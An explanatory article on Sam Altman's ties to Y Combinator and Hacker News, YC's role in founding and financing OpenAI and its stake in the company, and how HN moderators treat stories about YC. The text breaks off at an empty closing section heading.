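# Sam Altman, Y Combinator and Hacker News: how their ties affect discussion of OpenAI

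## Sam Altman's roles at Y Combinator and on Hacker News

Hacker News (HN) is an online forum where programmers and startup founders post links, vote on them and argue about them. It belongs to Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator that invests a small sum in each of a large batch of young companies and coaches their founders for about three months. Sam Altman ran YC from 2014 to 2019 and helped found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015. He is now OpenAI's chief executive, and YC has a financial interest in the company. HN users often discuss OpenAI, and some wonder whether YC's ties to Altman affect how stories rank.

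### Y Combinator and Hacker News

Paul Graham, Jessica Livingston, Robert Morris and Trevor Blackwell started Y Combinator in 2005, according to Graham's speaker biography for the 2013 GMIC technology conference. Graham is a programmer and essayist, and Livingston is his wife. Their firm funded Airbnb, Dropbox, Stripe and Reddit. In March 2019, Y Combinator (2019) counted 1,900 companies and more than 4,000 alumni in its network, and put the companies' combined market value at around $150 billion. For its latest batch, it had received over 12,000 applications and funded just over 200.

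HN opened in 2007, and Graham worked on it for its first years. In 2014 he split the work among several people, as he explained in a post listed on Y Combinator's *Paul Graham* author page. Users submit links, which start with one point and gain more from upvotes. Software ranks the front page mostly by points and age, so a story that gets no votes in its first hours usually disappears. Users also comment in nested threads and vote on the comments.

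Votes on a user's contributions add up to a score called karma, which unlocks privileges. In *An Update on Hacker News*, Altman (2014) explained that users needed 30 karma to flag a comment as inappropriate and much more to downvote. Enough flags "kill" a comment, which hides it from most readers. Moderators review what users flag, restore some of it, and revoke flagging privileges from people who misuse them.

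Altman wrote that update as YC's president, a year before YC changed HN's standing within the firm, and he had a say in HN's rules. He described an experiment in which the software automatically killed heavily downvoted comments. Users objected that this punished unpopular opinions too harshly, and HN ended the experiment.

### From Loopt to OpenAI

Altman was one of the first founders YC funded. In 2005, as a 19-year-old Stanford student, he started Loopt, a phone app that let people see their friends on a map, which joined YC's first batch that summer. The payments company Green Dot bought Loopt in 2012, according to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016).

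*Sam Altman's Knack for Dodging Bullets*, a Wall Street Journal article from late 2023, reports that senior Loopt employees twice urged the board to fire Altman for what they called deceptive and chaotic behavior. The board kept him. People familiar with Altman's thinking told the Journal that he recalls no complaints beyond the normal annual review.

Graham thought very highly of Altman. In 2008 he wrote that if you dropped Altman on an island full of cannibals and came back in five years, Altman would be king. The Ringer (2026) repeated the line during this year's trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. After Loopt was sold, Graham spent more than a year recruiting Altman to lead YC. On February 21, 2014, Graham (2014) announced the appointment in *Sam Altman for President*. He gave growth as the reason for the change and called Altman "fearsomely effective" and "fundamentally benevolent."

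The president of YC has less direct power than the title suggests, because YC owns only a small part of each company. "At best you can govern," Altman told Fortune's editor in an interview that Sataua (2026) wrote up this September in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*. He did have power inside YC, and he used it to expand. In *YC Changes*, published in September 2016, he set out a new structure with himself as president of YC Group and Michael Seibel as chief executive of the accelerator. By then he was also co-chairman of OpenAI, which had started with support from YC Research, YC's nonprofit laboratory.

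Altman's work at OpenAI gradually crowded out his job at YC. People who spoke to the Journal remembered him as barely present at YC's headquarters by early 2018. On March 8, 2019, YC announced that he was stepping down as president. On May 20, Altman (2019) named Geoff Ralston, a YC partner for eight years, as the new president and wrote that he was excited to focus on OpenAI "more fully." He has been OpenAI's chief executive since then, except for a few days in November 2023 after its board fired him.

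### The sama account

Altman posts on HN as sama. His best-known appearance is probably the long question-and-answer session of October 2015, which VentureBeat covered. Most of it concerned applications to YC and startup life. Altman said he had no plans for a YC branch elsewhere in the United States, and promised an improved stock plan for startups' early employees. He also took questions about YC Research, which he had just announced. He would not name its fields, saying only that they were interesting, but Greg Brockman, formerly of Stripe, was already publicly linked to it. Brockman co-founded OpenAI two months later.

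A February 2026 copy of the account's pages gives a fuller picture. The latest thirty submissions by sama run from October 2016 to November 2021. Twelve are talks from Startup School, YC's free course for founders. One, from November 2018, is a thank-you to the moderators dang (Daniel Gackle) and sctb, which reached 950 points. Six concern OpenAI or Brockman:

| Date | Submission | Points | Comments |
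|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 5, 2016 | OpenAI Universe, software for training AI on games and websites | 1,021 | 129 |
| Jan 13, 2017 | Brockman's essay "#define CTO OpenAI" | 253 | 42 |
| Mar 7, 2017 | "Greg," Altman's blog post about Brockman | 376 | 91 |
| Apr 13, 2019 | Livestream of OpenAI Five, a team of game-playing AIs | 4 | none shown |
| Jul 30, 2019 | Brockman's essay on learning machine learning | 290 | 47 |
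| Jan 5, 2021 | CLIP, a model that connects text and images | 119 | 10 |

The scores are uneven, and nine of the thirty submissions got six points or fewer. These include the OpenAI livestream and the news that the fusion company Helion had raised $500 million, which got one point. This is weak evidence that Altman's name alone is not enough to move a link up the front page, since users may have voted for someone else's submission of the same news, and the scores don't show what moderators did. The list has no submission from Altman for GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT or GPT-4, so any attention those releases got on HN did not come from him posting the links.

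Commenting on Hacker News as sama in 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was new, Altman wrote that people should be impressed by it but should also recognize how far it was from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He said the model was "clearly missing something fundamental relative to human understanding." He also thought it responsible to "treat near-term AGI as a real possibility" and prepare for it, and he expected very powerful tools short of AGI in the coming years.

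Users challenged Altman in their replies. One objected that he had confused how far GPT-3's behavior was from AGI's with how many years it would take to reach AGI. Another asked why the authorities should not arrest people who build AGI, given the risk of human extinction.

By then he was already an infrequent visitor. In the second half of 2018, a user had asked him to drop in more often and respond to criticism of YC, citing the silence around its move into China. He could be accommodating when he did take part. In a discussion of his January 2019 essay "How to Be Successful," a reader suggested adding a point he had made in the comments to the essay, and Altman added it as a footnote.

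Altman posted almost nothing on HN after 2020. In a comment from the middle of 2021, he wrote "AI FTW!" and jokingly asked dang not to ban him for low quality. His next comment, "we make a little money on it!", is the latest in the copy. It is undated, but a user replied to welcome him back after about 611 days and linked to the joke. HN numbers its items in sequence, and the joke's number places it at the end of June 2021, so the later comment dates from about the start of March 2023. "It" was probably access to the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had just begun selling to developers.

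A February 2026 copy of Altman's Hacker News posting history has no submissions after November 5, 2021 and no comments after about March 2023, so it has none from the week OpenAI's board fired him. He may have posted since the copy was made, and a public posting history would not show private contact with the moderators.

### How Altman left Y Combinator

How Altman left YC affects how strongly his tie to the firm suggests favorable treatment on Hacker News. YC would have less reason to protect him on its forum if it had pushed him out for dishonesty than if it had parted from him reluctantly.

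For four years, public accounts described Altman's departure from YC as uneventful. But Al-Sibai's *This Apparently Wasn't the First Time Sam Altman Was Dramatically Fired* relayed a November 2023 Washington Post report that Graham had fired him. The Journal's article followed within weeks. Its sources attributed the break to Altman's divided attention. They said partners complained that he put OpenAI and other personal projects ahead of YC, and that the firm's leaders asked him to resign. There was also resentment that Altman kept his own venture fund, Hydrazine, while barring other partners from running theirs. One of those partners was Garry Tan, who became YC's chief executive in 2023.

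Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz made a more serious charge in a New Yorker investigation, which Semafor covered on April 6 in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). John Gruber quotes the relevant passage in Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). Farrow and Marantz write that by 2018, several partners were frustrated enough to complain to Graham. He and Livingston had a frank conversation with Altman, who agreed to leave, but Graham told people afterward that Altman resisted in practice. In private, they report, Graham was unambiguous that Altman was removed because the partners mistrusted him, and he once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time."

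Graham denies this account. He told the Journal in 2023 that if anyone "fired" Altman it was Livingston, and that the word was wrong because Altman agreed immediately. Livingston confirmed this. Graham gave a longer version in 2024. He wrote that Altman had been running both YC and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, a company that could take investors' money, with Altman as its chief executive, Livingston told him that YC should find someone else if he was going to work on OpenAI full-time. Graham wrote that they "didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," and would have been equally happy if he had found another chief executive for OpenAI and stayed at YC.

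After the New Yorker piece, Graham repeated the denial and explained the remark about lying. He recalled that after Altman resigned, a partner told him that he and some others had been unhappy with Altman's leadership. Graham replied that Altman had told him all the partners were happy, so Altman was either out of touch or lying. He added that every YC president tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor said it too and was also mistaken.

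Nobody claims that Altman started the conversation about leaving, and Graham accepts that some partners were unhappy. The New Yorker and Graham disagree about the order of events and the reason for Altman's departure. In the New Yorker's version, the complaints reached Graham first and caused the departure. In Graham's, the conversation he recalls came afterward, and the problem was that Altman had two jobs. A dated message from 2018 would do much to settle the disagreement.

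Farrow and Marantz say they relied on several YC founders and partners and on materials from the time, which is better than relying on memory alone. But the quoted passage doesn't identify the materials or the colleagues who heard the "lying" remark, so a reader cannot check its wording or context. Graham is the best witness to his own reasons, but he is describing them years later, about someone he recruited and championed. He also told The New Yorker that, lacking the legal power to fire anyone, "all we could do was apply moral pressure," which fits poorly with a free choice between two jobs. His dates are a small problem too, because OpenAI made the for-profit subsidiary public on March 11, 2019, three days after YC announced that Altman was stepping down. His sequence works only if Altman had already told YC's founders about the plan privately, which is quite plausible.

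YC's own announcement comes closest to hard evidence, though accounts differ on when it appeared. Farrow and Marantz describe a May 2019 post about YC's new president, with an asterisk leading to the words "Sam is transitioning to Chairman of YC." But those words were already public in March. Somerville (2019), in *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, reported for Reuters on March 8 that Altman would remain as chairman, and the sentence also appears in People Matters' *Silicon Valley Accelerator Y Combinator's President Sam Altman to step down*. A 2024 copy of the May post, which introduced Ralston, has no asterisk, and in it Altman calls himself "an advisor." The New Yorker most likely combined the two posts, though YC could have removed a note from the May post before 2024.

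By April 2024, every sentence about Altman had been removed from the March post. Farrow and Marantz report an intermediate version that said he had "stepped away from any formal position at YC." According to the Journal, Altman proposed the chairmanship to smooth his exit and announced it before the partners had agreed, which they never did. If so, he overstated his position in public, including on HN, where he wrote, evidently in the same weeks, that he would "still be involved." Graham's account doesn't explain why the title disappeared. The title's withdrawal shows only that the arrangement fell through, not whether the partners thought Altman dishonest or merely absent. A 2021 securities filing still listed him as YC's chairman, but that settles little, because Altman says he learned of the filing much later.

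Gruber noticed that in all these replies Graham never quite said that Altman is honest. Later in April, as the Musk trial opened, Graham defended Altman by comparing him to others, saying in a tweet quoted by The Ringer that Altman was "not qualitatively different from other powerful people" in Silicon Valley. Altman maintains that YC never fired him and that he did not resist leaving. At the trial in May, he confirmed that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through YC, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

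## Y Combinator's part in founding and financing OpenAI

The indirect interest in OpenAI that Altman confirmed in court comes from YC's investment in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. YC's involvement began in 2015, when Altman planned OpenAI as a YC project. That early support went to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, so YC could not make money from it. The later investment may be worth billions of dollars.

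### From "YC AI" to OpenAI

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether YC should "start a Manhattan Project for AI." A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the people who built it would get startup-like pay if it worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation." Tech Emails, an archive of technology executives' correspondence, lists Altman's message among the documents from Musk's lawsuit.

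By June 24 Altman had a five-part plan. He suggested starting with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits (2026). Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would govern the lab. Researchers would get a competitive salary, plus YC equity for the upside. Altman thought YC equity would reduce the conflict of interest because its value would not depend on what the researchers built. Musk agreed to the whole plan.

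Altman made part of this public in the autumn of 2015. *YC Research* (Altman, 2015) announced a nonprofit lab for work poorly suited to startups, such as very long projects or technology that no single company should own. Altman pledged $10 million of his own money and said the lab would start with one group, which he expected to announce in a month or two. He wrote that YC was not doing this to help its startups or add to its "bottom line."

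That first group was the AI lab, which by November had the working name YC AI. On November 20 Altman told Musk that it would be a Delaware nonprofit, with the two of them and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever on its board. But Musk wanted the lab to be "independent from (but supported by) YC, not what sounds like a subsidiary." He also thought that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary made people's incentives less clear, and suggested an ordinary corporation alongside a nonprofit.

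Two days later Greg Brockman sent Musk a link to a draft of the launch announcement on Quip, a document-sharing service. YC Research's Quip document *Introducing YC AI* is almost certainly that draft. It puts YC at the center and cites commitments of just over $100 million, and Musk asked Brockman to change both that same evening. He said the figure would sound hopeless next to Google's and Facebook's spending. Quip documents stay editable, so the wording may have changed since, but it's hard to see why anyone would have written YC back in after the launch.

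The draft calls the lab the first group "in" YC Research and names Y Combinator itself as a donor, alongside Altman, Brockman, Musk, Jessica Livingston, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon and Infosys. OpenAI's launch announcement on December 11 named YC Research as a donor instead of Y Combinator and put the total commitments at $1 billion, the figure Musk had proposed. Y Combinator's *OpenAI* (2015), a two-sentence notice from the same day, called OpenAI "the first group affiliated with YC Research," so the wording had changed from "in" to "affiliated with" within three weeks.

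Brockman gave the same history at this year's trial. The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, summarized his testimony: OpenAI "was initially supposed to be part of Y Combinator, as a research arm." "A YC project" is therefore a fair description of the plan but a poor one of the organization that launched, which was a separate nonprofit co-chaired by Musk and Altman.

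### What YC gave the nonprofit

YC's most direct contribution was probably equity for the first employees. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk about their offer letters, which came from YC Research and offered a salary of $175,000. A separate letter gave each person 0.25% of every YC batch they were present for, formally as payment for advising YC. Musk accepted this on the condition that the default become a cash bonus, which people could swap for stock in YC or possibly SpaceX.

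By February 2016 the founding team had salaries of $275,000 plus 0.25% in YC stock. They could take a bonus of $125,000 a year instead of the stock. Brockman told Musk that a $125,000 bonus was equivalent to 0.12% in YC, after steeply discounting the stock because no one could sell it for eight years, though he admitted that it was hard to value exactly. At that rate, a founding employee's 0.25% was worth about $260,000, nearly as much as the salary.

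These grants gave OpenAI's researchers a stake in YC's startups but didn't give YC a stake in OpenAI. It isn't clear who bore the cost. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified in May that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million and then gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity he held. Some of the YC stock may therefore have been his own.

OpenAI and YC Research also shared managers. Chris Clark was chief operating officer of both in 2016, when YC Research paid him $164,871 and OpenAI paid him $40,942. In 2017 they also shared a general counsel, David Lansky. Musk paid the rent on OpenAI's offices until 2020, so YC housed OpenAI only briefly, if at all.

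The cash is harder to trace because three nonprofits had some connection to YC or Altman: OpenAI, YC Research, and a grant-making charity called YC Org. The table combines tax-return data from two pages published by the news organization ProPublica, *Openai Inc* and *Open Research Lab Inc* (YC Research's current legal name).

| Year | Contributions to OpenAI's nonprofit | Contributions to YC Research |
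|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $1.0 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $5.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $1.6 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $1.7 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $4.1 million |

OpenAI's nonprofit raised about $133 million over these five years, or 13% of the $1 billion announced at its launch. OpenAI has said that less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

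YC Research cannot have been a large donor, although the launch announcement named it as one. It spent $12.2 million in 2016 and 2017 together, and $7.1 million of that was pay for its own managers and staff. That left about $5.1 million, and it is very unlikely that all of it went to OpenAI. YC Research's debts also exceeded its assets at the end of both years. Donations to YC Research took four years to pass a total of $10 million, the sum Altman had pledged at the start.

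YC Org gave much more, granting OpenAI $16,028,500 in 2017, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. That was nearly half of what OpenAI's nonprofit received that year. Altman was YC Org's chief executive, and it paid no salaries.

But YC Org may mostly have passed on other people's money. Its 2017 tax return, as republished by Siviq, lists $21.6 million in grants and a fall in net assets from $5.5 million to under $50,000. This implies that it took in about $16.1 million that year, almost exactly what it gave OpenAI. Musk's foundation had given YC Org $10 million in 2016, as Brown reported for the news site Inverse, citing the Guardian. YC Org's 2017 income may match what it gave OpenAI only by coincidence, and the return's totals don't identify that year's donors, but it would still be a mistake to treat the $16 million as YC's own money.

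On June 5, 2020, YC added a note to its 2015 announcement of YC Research, saying that the lab had become OpenResearch, that neither it nor its projects were still affiliated with YC, and that they had already been operating independently for several years. Altman was still an unpaid director of OpenResearch in 2024, and OpenResearch lists him on its board.

### The investment in the for-profit subsidiary

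OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary because it needed far more money for computing than donors would give. It announced the subsidiary in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, according to its timeline of its dispute with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). YC invested in the subsidiary, though outsiders learned of this slowly. In May 2024 Paul Graham said he knew of no YC holding in OpenAI. Minutes later he added that YC's later-stage fund had invested $10 million in the subsidiary.

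The quick correction suggests that Graham had forgotten the investment or never followed it closely, having handed YC to Altman five years before OpenAI had any shares to sell. If so, one of YC's founders could discuss OpenAI in public without having the firm's stake in mind.

John Gruber wrote about the size of YC's stake in OpenAI in May 2026. He had noticed that The New Yorker quoted Graham several times on Altman's trustworthiness without mentioning that YC might own part of OpenAI. When he asked around, an unnamed person "who knows several OpenAI investors" told him that YC held about 0.6%, which would be worth about $5.1 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion.

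Gruber's 0.6% figure comes from a single anonymous source, apparently reporting secondhand, so it is worth checking. If YC invested only the $10 million that Graham mentioned and still holds 0.6%, it must have bought at least that percentage, because new share issues dilute existing holders. OpenAI would then have been worth at most about $1.7 billion when YC invested, which is plausible for a deal around 2019 but far too low for one after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The two figures are therefore consistent if YC was among the first investors.

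The original cap on returns is a bigger problem for Gruber's figure. OpenAI's first outside investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The limit on a $10 million investment was $1 billion. Gruber's $5.1 billion, about 510 times the investment, would have been impossible under those terms.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock, which rises in value with the company and has no cap. A stake worth $5.1 billion is therefore possible now. OpenAI has not published the rate at which YC's old interest was converted into new shares, so if Gruber's source was quoting a percentage from before the restructuring, YC's current percentage could be different.

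Most of the value did not go to early investors like YC. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, held OpenAI shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is over thirty times Gruber's figure for YC.

Gruber argued that journalists who quote Graham as a character witness for Altman should disclose the stake, and this seems right. He added that the money doesn't invalidate Graham's opinion. But he also wrote that Graham "personally has billions of dollars at stake," which doesn't follow from his own number. Outside investors usually supply most of a venture fund's money, and the firm that runs the fund commonly keeps about a fifth of the profit. On those terms YC's partners would share roughly $1 billion. Graham and Livingston would get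 part of that, plus the return on any money they had put into the fund. YC's actual terms are private, so Graham's share could be larger or much smaller.

The exact size of YC's stake hardly matters for HN, because YC would have a financial reason to want OpenAI to do well whether the stake were worth $500 million or $5 billion. That is a motive for favoring OpenAI on the forum, but it is not evidence that anyone did.

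### Altman's indirect stake and what he disclosed

In May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Altman, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this answer "only half the truth." In a passage that Gruber quotes, Marcus wrote that Altman owned a stake in YC, which owned a stake in OpenAI, and that he should have said so. Marcus guessed that this indirect stake might be worth tens of millions of dollars.

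Altman's admission in court on May 12, 2026, confirmed the main point. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, used it to attack Altman's honesty and challenged him for telling the Senate he had no equity without mentioning the interest, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Whether Altman misled the Senate depends on what "equity in OpenAI" means. An investor in a fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares, so his answer was accurate in that narrow sense. No one has produced evidence that he held shares directly. But Kennedy had asked about money, and a listener would have concluded that Altman gained nothing if OpenAI's value rose. He could have corrected that impression in one sentence. Marcus's phrase seems fair, even if what Altman left out was small.

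Asked at the trial about his investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and recused himself from transactions where appropriate. That answer doesn't really address what he told the senators. His lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew. By then the House Oversight Committee had begun an investigation, and Republican state attorneys general were calling for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to review Altman's investments.

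Musk lost the case. According to OpenAI's own page about the dispute, the jury found against him and the court affirmed the result. Musk had sued over the alleged betrayal of a charity, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the Senate answer was misleading.

Altman played down his financial interest again this autumn, telling Vanity Fair that he had a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old YC investment (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He also said he wished he had just taken equity. Going without it had turned out to be "this big trust-destroying thing," he said, because most people don't think about money that way.

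Outsiders can't check how small Altman's "sliver" is, because his share of YC's position in OpenAI is private. The value of his interest is that share multiplied by YC's share of OpenAI, which Gruber's source supplied, and by OpenAI's valuation, which investors have set. If Altman holds 1% of YC's position, his interest would be worth about $51 million, which would fit Marcus's guess. If he holds 0.1%, it would be worth about $5 million. Given his other investments, either amount could be a "sliver" to him. What he would receive also depends on the type of holding, since someone who put cash into the fund and someone with a partner's cut of its profits would get different amounts from the same gain.

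OpenAI's planned public share sale has not yet filled the gap. In June the company submitted preliminary paperwork to the SEC, but the filing is confidential (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected it to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's personal investments. That scrutiny will have to wait, because Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026.

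Even a public prospectus might not show the YC tie. US rules require companies to name shareholders with more than 5% and to list the shares that directors and top executives control. YC's reported stake is far below 5%, and Altman probably does not control the fund's shares, in which case they would not count as his. OpenAI could still choose to describe the interest, and after the trial its lawyers may well advise it to.

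### Usage credits for YC startups

In May 2026, the month of the trial, Altman proposed that OpenAI give every startup in YC's current batch $2 million in OpenAI tokens, meaning credit for using its models, in return for equity. AI Brief's *OpenAI offers $2M in tokens to every current YC startup* (2026), which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, puts the batch at about 169 companies. If all of them accepted, OpenAI would give out about $338 million in credits, though its actual cost would depend on what it spends to run the models.

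The contract is an uncapped SAFE, short for "simple agreement for future equity." OpenAI gets no shares until the startup next sells stock at a set price. The $2 million then converts into shares at that round's valuation. If investors value the startup at $40 million, OpenAI gets roughly 5% of it. "Uncapped" means the valuation used for the conversion has no ceiling, so a startup that grows quickly before raising money gives up a smaller stake.

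AI Brief called the move "clever and controversial." Running AI models is one of the largest early costs for many startups, and the credits would cover much of it. They would also push a whole batch of companies to build on OpenAI's models rather than a competitor's, and the founders would give up part of their companies in exchange.

The offer adds a link between OpenAI and people who are likely to use HN. Founders who accept would have OpenAI as both a supplier and a future shareholder, which might make some of them less willing to criticize it in public. The offer doesn't give them a share in OpenAI, so they wouldn't gain directly from a rise in its value.

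## How Hacker News moderates stories about its owner

Y Combinator's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to want good news about the company on Hacker News, and the site's moderators can lower a story's rank without readers noticing. The moderators say they do this less to stories about Y Combinator than to other stories, but outsiders can check only part of that claim.

### What moves a story up or down

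YC released an early version of the code that ranks stories by points and age, and *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) points out that age has more effect than votes. *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013) gives this formula for a story's score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{points} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

A two-hour-old story with 101 points and no penalty scores about 3.3. A ten-hour-old story would need almost 1,200 points to match it. A penalty that halves a story's score lowers it as much as removing 58% of its votes. Hacker News may have changed the numbers since 2013, but it still explains in its FAQ that it divides points by a power of the time since submission.

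User flags lower a story's rank, and enough flags kill a story or comment. In *Analyzing HN moderation & censorship* (2017), the programmer Drew DeVault listed stories he thought users had flagged unfairly, some with as few as 12 points. He suspected that people use flags in place of downvotes, which HN doesn't offer on stories. Since 2015, users have been able to restore a dead post if enough of them "vouch" for it.

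HN's software also applies penalties. It looks for spam and voting rings (groups that coordinate their votes), and it demotes overheated discussions. Some accounts and websites have their own weighting.

Moderators can then change the result by hand. Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, told DeVault that downweighting is the only strong measure they use often, mostly on sensational or insubstantial posts. They bury duplicates far down the list, kill spam, and delete a post only when its author asks. They can also help a story by inviting its submitter to post it again, which gives it some starting votes and protects it from flags. They did this for DeVault's article criticizing HN's moderation.

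| Factor | Effect on a story | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Raise it | The point total |
| Age | Lowers it | The time since submission |
| User flags | Lower it or kill it | Sometimes a "flagged" or "dead" label, never the number of flags |
| Automatic penalties | Lower it or kill it | Only a "dead" label, if the software kills it |
| Moderators' downweights | Lower it | Nothing, unless a moderator mentions it |

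HN has no public moderation log. Readers can turn on a setting that shows dead posts, but HN leaves dead and flagged posts out of the data feed that outside programmers use. In a comment that Simon Willison quotes, dang explained that other sites had been displaying those posts as if they were normal.

### Who the moderators answer to

In *Meet the People Taking over Hacker News*, Graham (2014) put Gackle, who had been moderating HN for about 18 months, in charge of its community. In the same post, Graham made Garry Tan, now YC's chief executive, one of two people who would speak for YC on the forum. YC's partners also saw a version of HN with extra features. That July, YC's new website accidentally included a screenshot of this version, according to a reply in the HN thread *New Y Combinator Website* (2014). The reply called the extra features mundane and added that moderators saw yet another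 version.

On September 29, 2015, Altman took HN out of YC's investment branch and made it an autonomous unit (Altman, 2015, *Two HN Announcements*). He promised "full editorial independence" and expressed "absolute trust" in the decisions of Gackle, HN's lead moderator. But Gackle would report directly to Altman, who did not plan to be very involved. OpenAI launched ten weeks later with Altman as co-chairman, so for more than three years Gackle reported to someone who was also helping to run OpenAI.

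Altman did give Gackle the option of reporting to YC's Board of Overseers instead. This is a sensible safeguard, but Gackle would have had to invoke it himself, and there is no public record of whether he did.

It's also unclear who has supervised the moderators since Altman left YC in 2019. Y Combinator's *People* page, as of May 2026, lists Gackle and Tom Howard under "Hacker News" and names no manager for them. They presumably answer to whoever runs YC, currently Tan, but YC doesn't appear to have said so publicly. Howard had moderated for years before users learned of it in April 2025, when dang introduced him in *Tell HN* as the second public moderator.

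HN's FAQ still calls the HN team editorially independent. It also lists three benefits YC gets from the forum: front-page job ads for its startups, front-page launch posts for them, and orange usernames that let YC founders recognize each other. YC discloses these advantages, so they raise a different concern from secretly lowering a story's rank.

### The "less, not more" rule

Complaints of favoritism are older than OpenAI. In 2013 Graham denied to TechCrunch that HN was biased toward stories about YC startups, according to Wikipedia's *Hacker News* article. The moderators now usually answer such complaints by citing their rule that they moderate "less, not more" when YC or a YC startup is the topic. Gackle recalls Graham barking this rule at him, before he could grab a chair, on the first morning that Graham showed him how to moderate.

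Moderators still intervene in stories about YC companies, but less than they do in other stories. A full exemption would let any thin or angry post about a YC company keep a ranking that moderators would deny to a similar post about another company. If they would normally push a story off the front page, they might push a YC story only halfway down it.

As worded, the rule covers praise as well as criticism, so a flattering story about a YC startup should also get lighter moderation, which would help YC. This effect gets little attention because the moderators usually cite the rule when someone accuses them of hiding bad news.

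The moderators changed how they apply this rule around the start of 2023. Users had grown tired of people posting complaints on HN after a company's customer support failed them. HN already downweighted most such threads as repetitive, but it downweighted those about YC companies such as Stripe less. In January 2023 dang explained that moderators had begun to downweight the YC threads more, although still less than the others. The change probably improved the front page for most readers, but it also made some complaints about YC companies harder to find, and the moderators disclosed this only in comments.

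Sometimes the rule requires moderators to step in. In March 2026, a story involving YC or one of its startups missed the front page because it had set off the voting-ring detector. According to dang, the moderators merged two duplicate discussions and removed the penalty once they learned of it. A user suggested that innocent resubmissions had triggered the detector, but dang replied that these accounted for only 10% of the votes. Moderators can correct an automatic penalty only after they notice it, and by then the story has lost some rank because of its age.

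It is unclear how the rule applies to OpenAI. OpenAI has ties to YC but never went through the accelerator, so a literal reading of the rule excludes it. None of the moderators' statements described here extends the rule to OpenAI news in general. The rule plainly covers a story about YC's investment in OpenAI, because YC is the topic. The moderators could reasonably apply their ordinary standards to stories about a new model, a lawsuit or a complaint about ChatGPT.

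### The 2024 accusation

In autumn 2024, a blog post called "Y Combinator Traded Prestige for Growth" reached the top of HN and then fell. The post followed a dispute over PearAI, a YC startup that had copied another company's open-source code editor. An article on Indie Hackers, a site for small-business founders, then said HN had apparently pushed the post down by hand. HN users discussed the accusation in a thread with the article's title, *The AI startup drama that's damaging Y Combinator's reputation*.

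The moderators had downweighted the post because it was a poor fit for HN, but by less than usual because it was about YC. According to dang, it dropped from first place to fifteenth and spent five hours on the front page. He said an equally insubstantial article on another subject might have gone to "#55 or whatever," which is off the front page. He argued that the moderators had raised the post compared with their usual practice.

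A user called snakeyjake compared the post with the rest of the front page. Eight of the top ten stories had been there longer with far fewer votes and comments, including one that had lasted 11 hours with a quarter of the votes. Another user thought the post might have fallen because votes were slowing, and others blamed user flags. These explanations were at best incomplete, since dang confirmed the downweight. People looking at a graph of the post's rank couldn't tell what had moved it.

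So moderators did push the post down, as alleged. The open question is whether they treated it better than they would have treated a similar post about another company. Vote counts can't settle that, because HN routinely downweights popular stories. A fairer test would compare how far many posts about startup drama fell, with and without a YC connection. Without that comparison, readers have to rely on dang's account of where the post would otherwise have ended up.

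### The May 2026 post about YC's stake

The rule also applied to John Gruber's post about the size of YC's stake in OpenAI. The post was on HN's front page about three hours after submission. One commenter noted that the discussion was quiet for a front-page story, and another brought up the moderators' special treatment of YC stories.

A moderator replied that they had not downweighted Gruber's post. They called it neither very substantive nor intellectually interesting, and said they would have downweighted a similar post on another subject. If so, Gruber's post got better treatment than the 2024 one, which moderators pushed down.

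This is some evidence against suppression, because the post embarrassed both YC and Altman and readers could see it near the top of the site. It is weaker evidence that the moderators were lenient, because Gruber had published what was apparently the first sourced figure for YC's stake, which seems newsworthy enough for the front page under ordinary standards. The comment also couldn't cover what happened to the post afterward.

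### What outsiders can check

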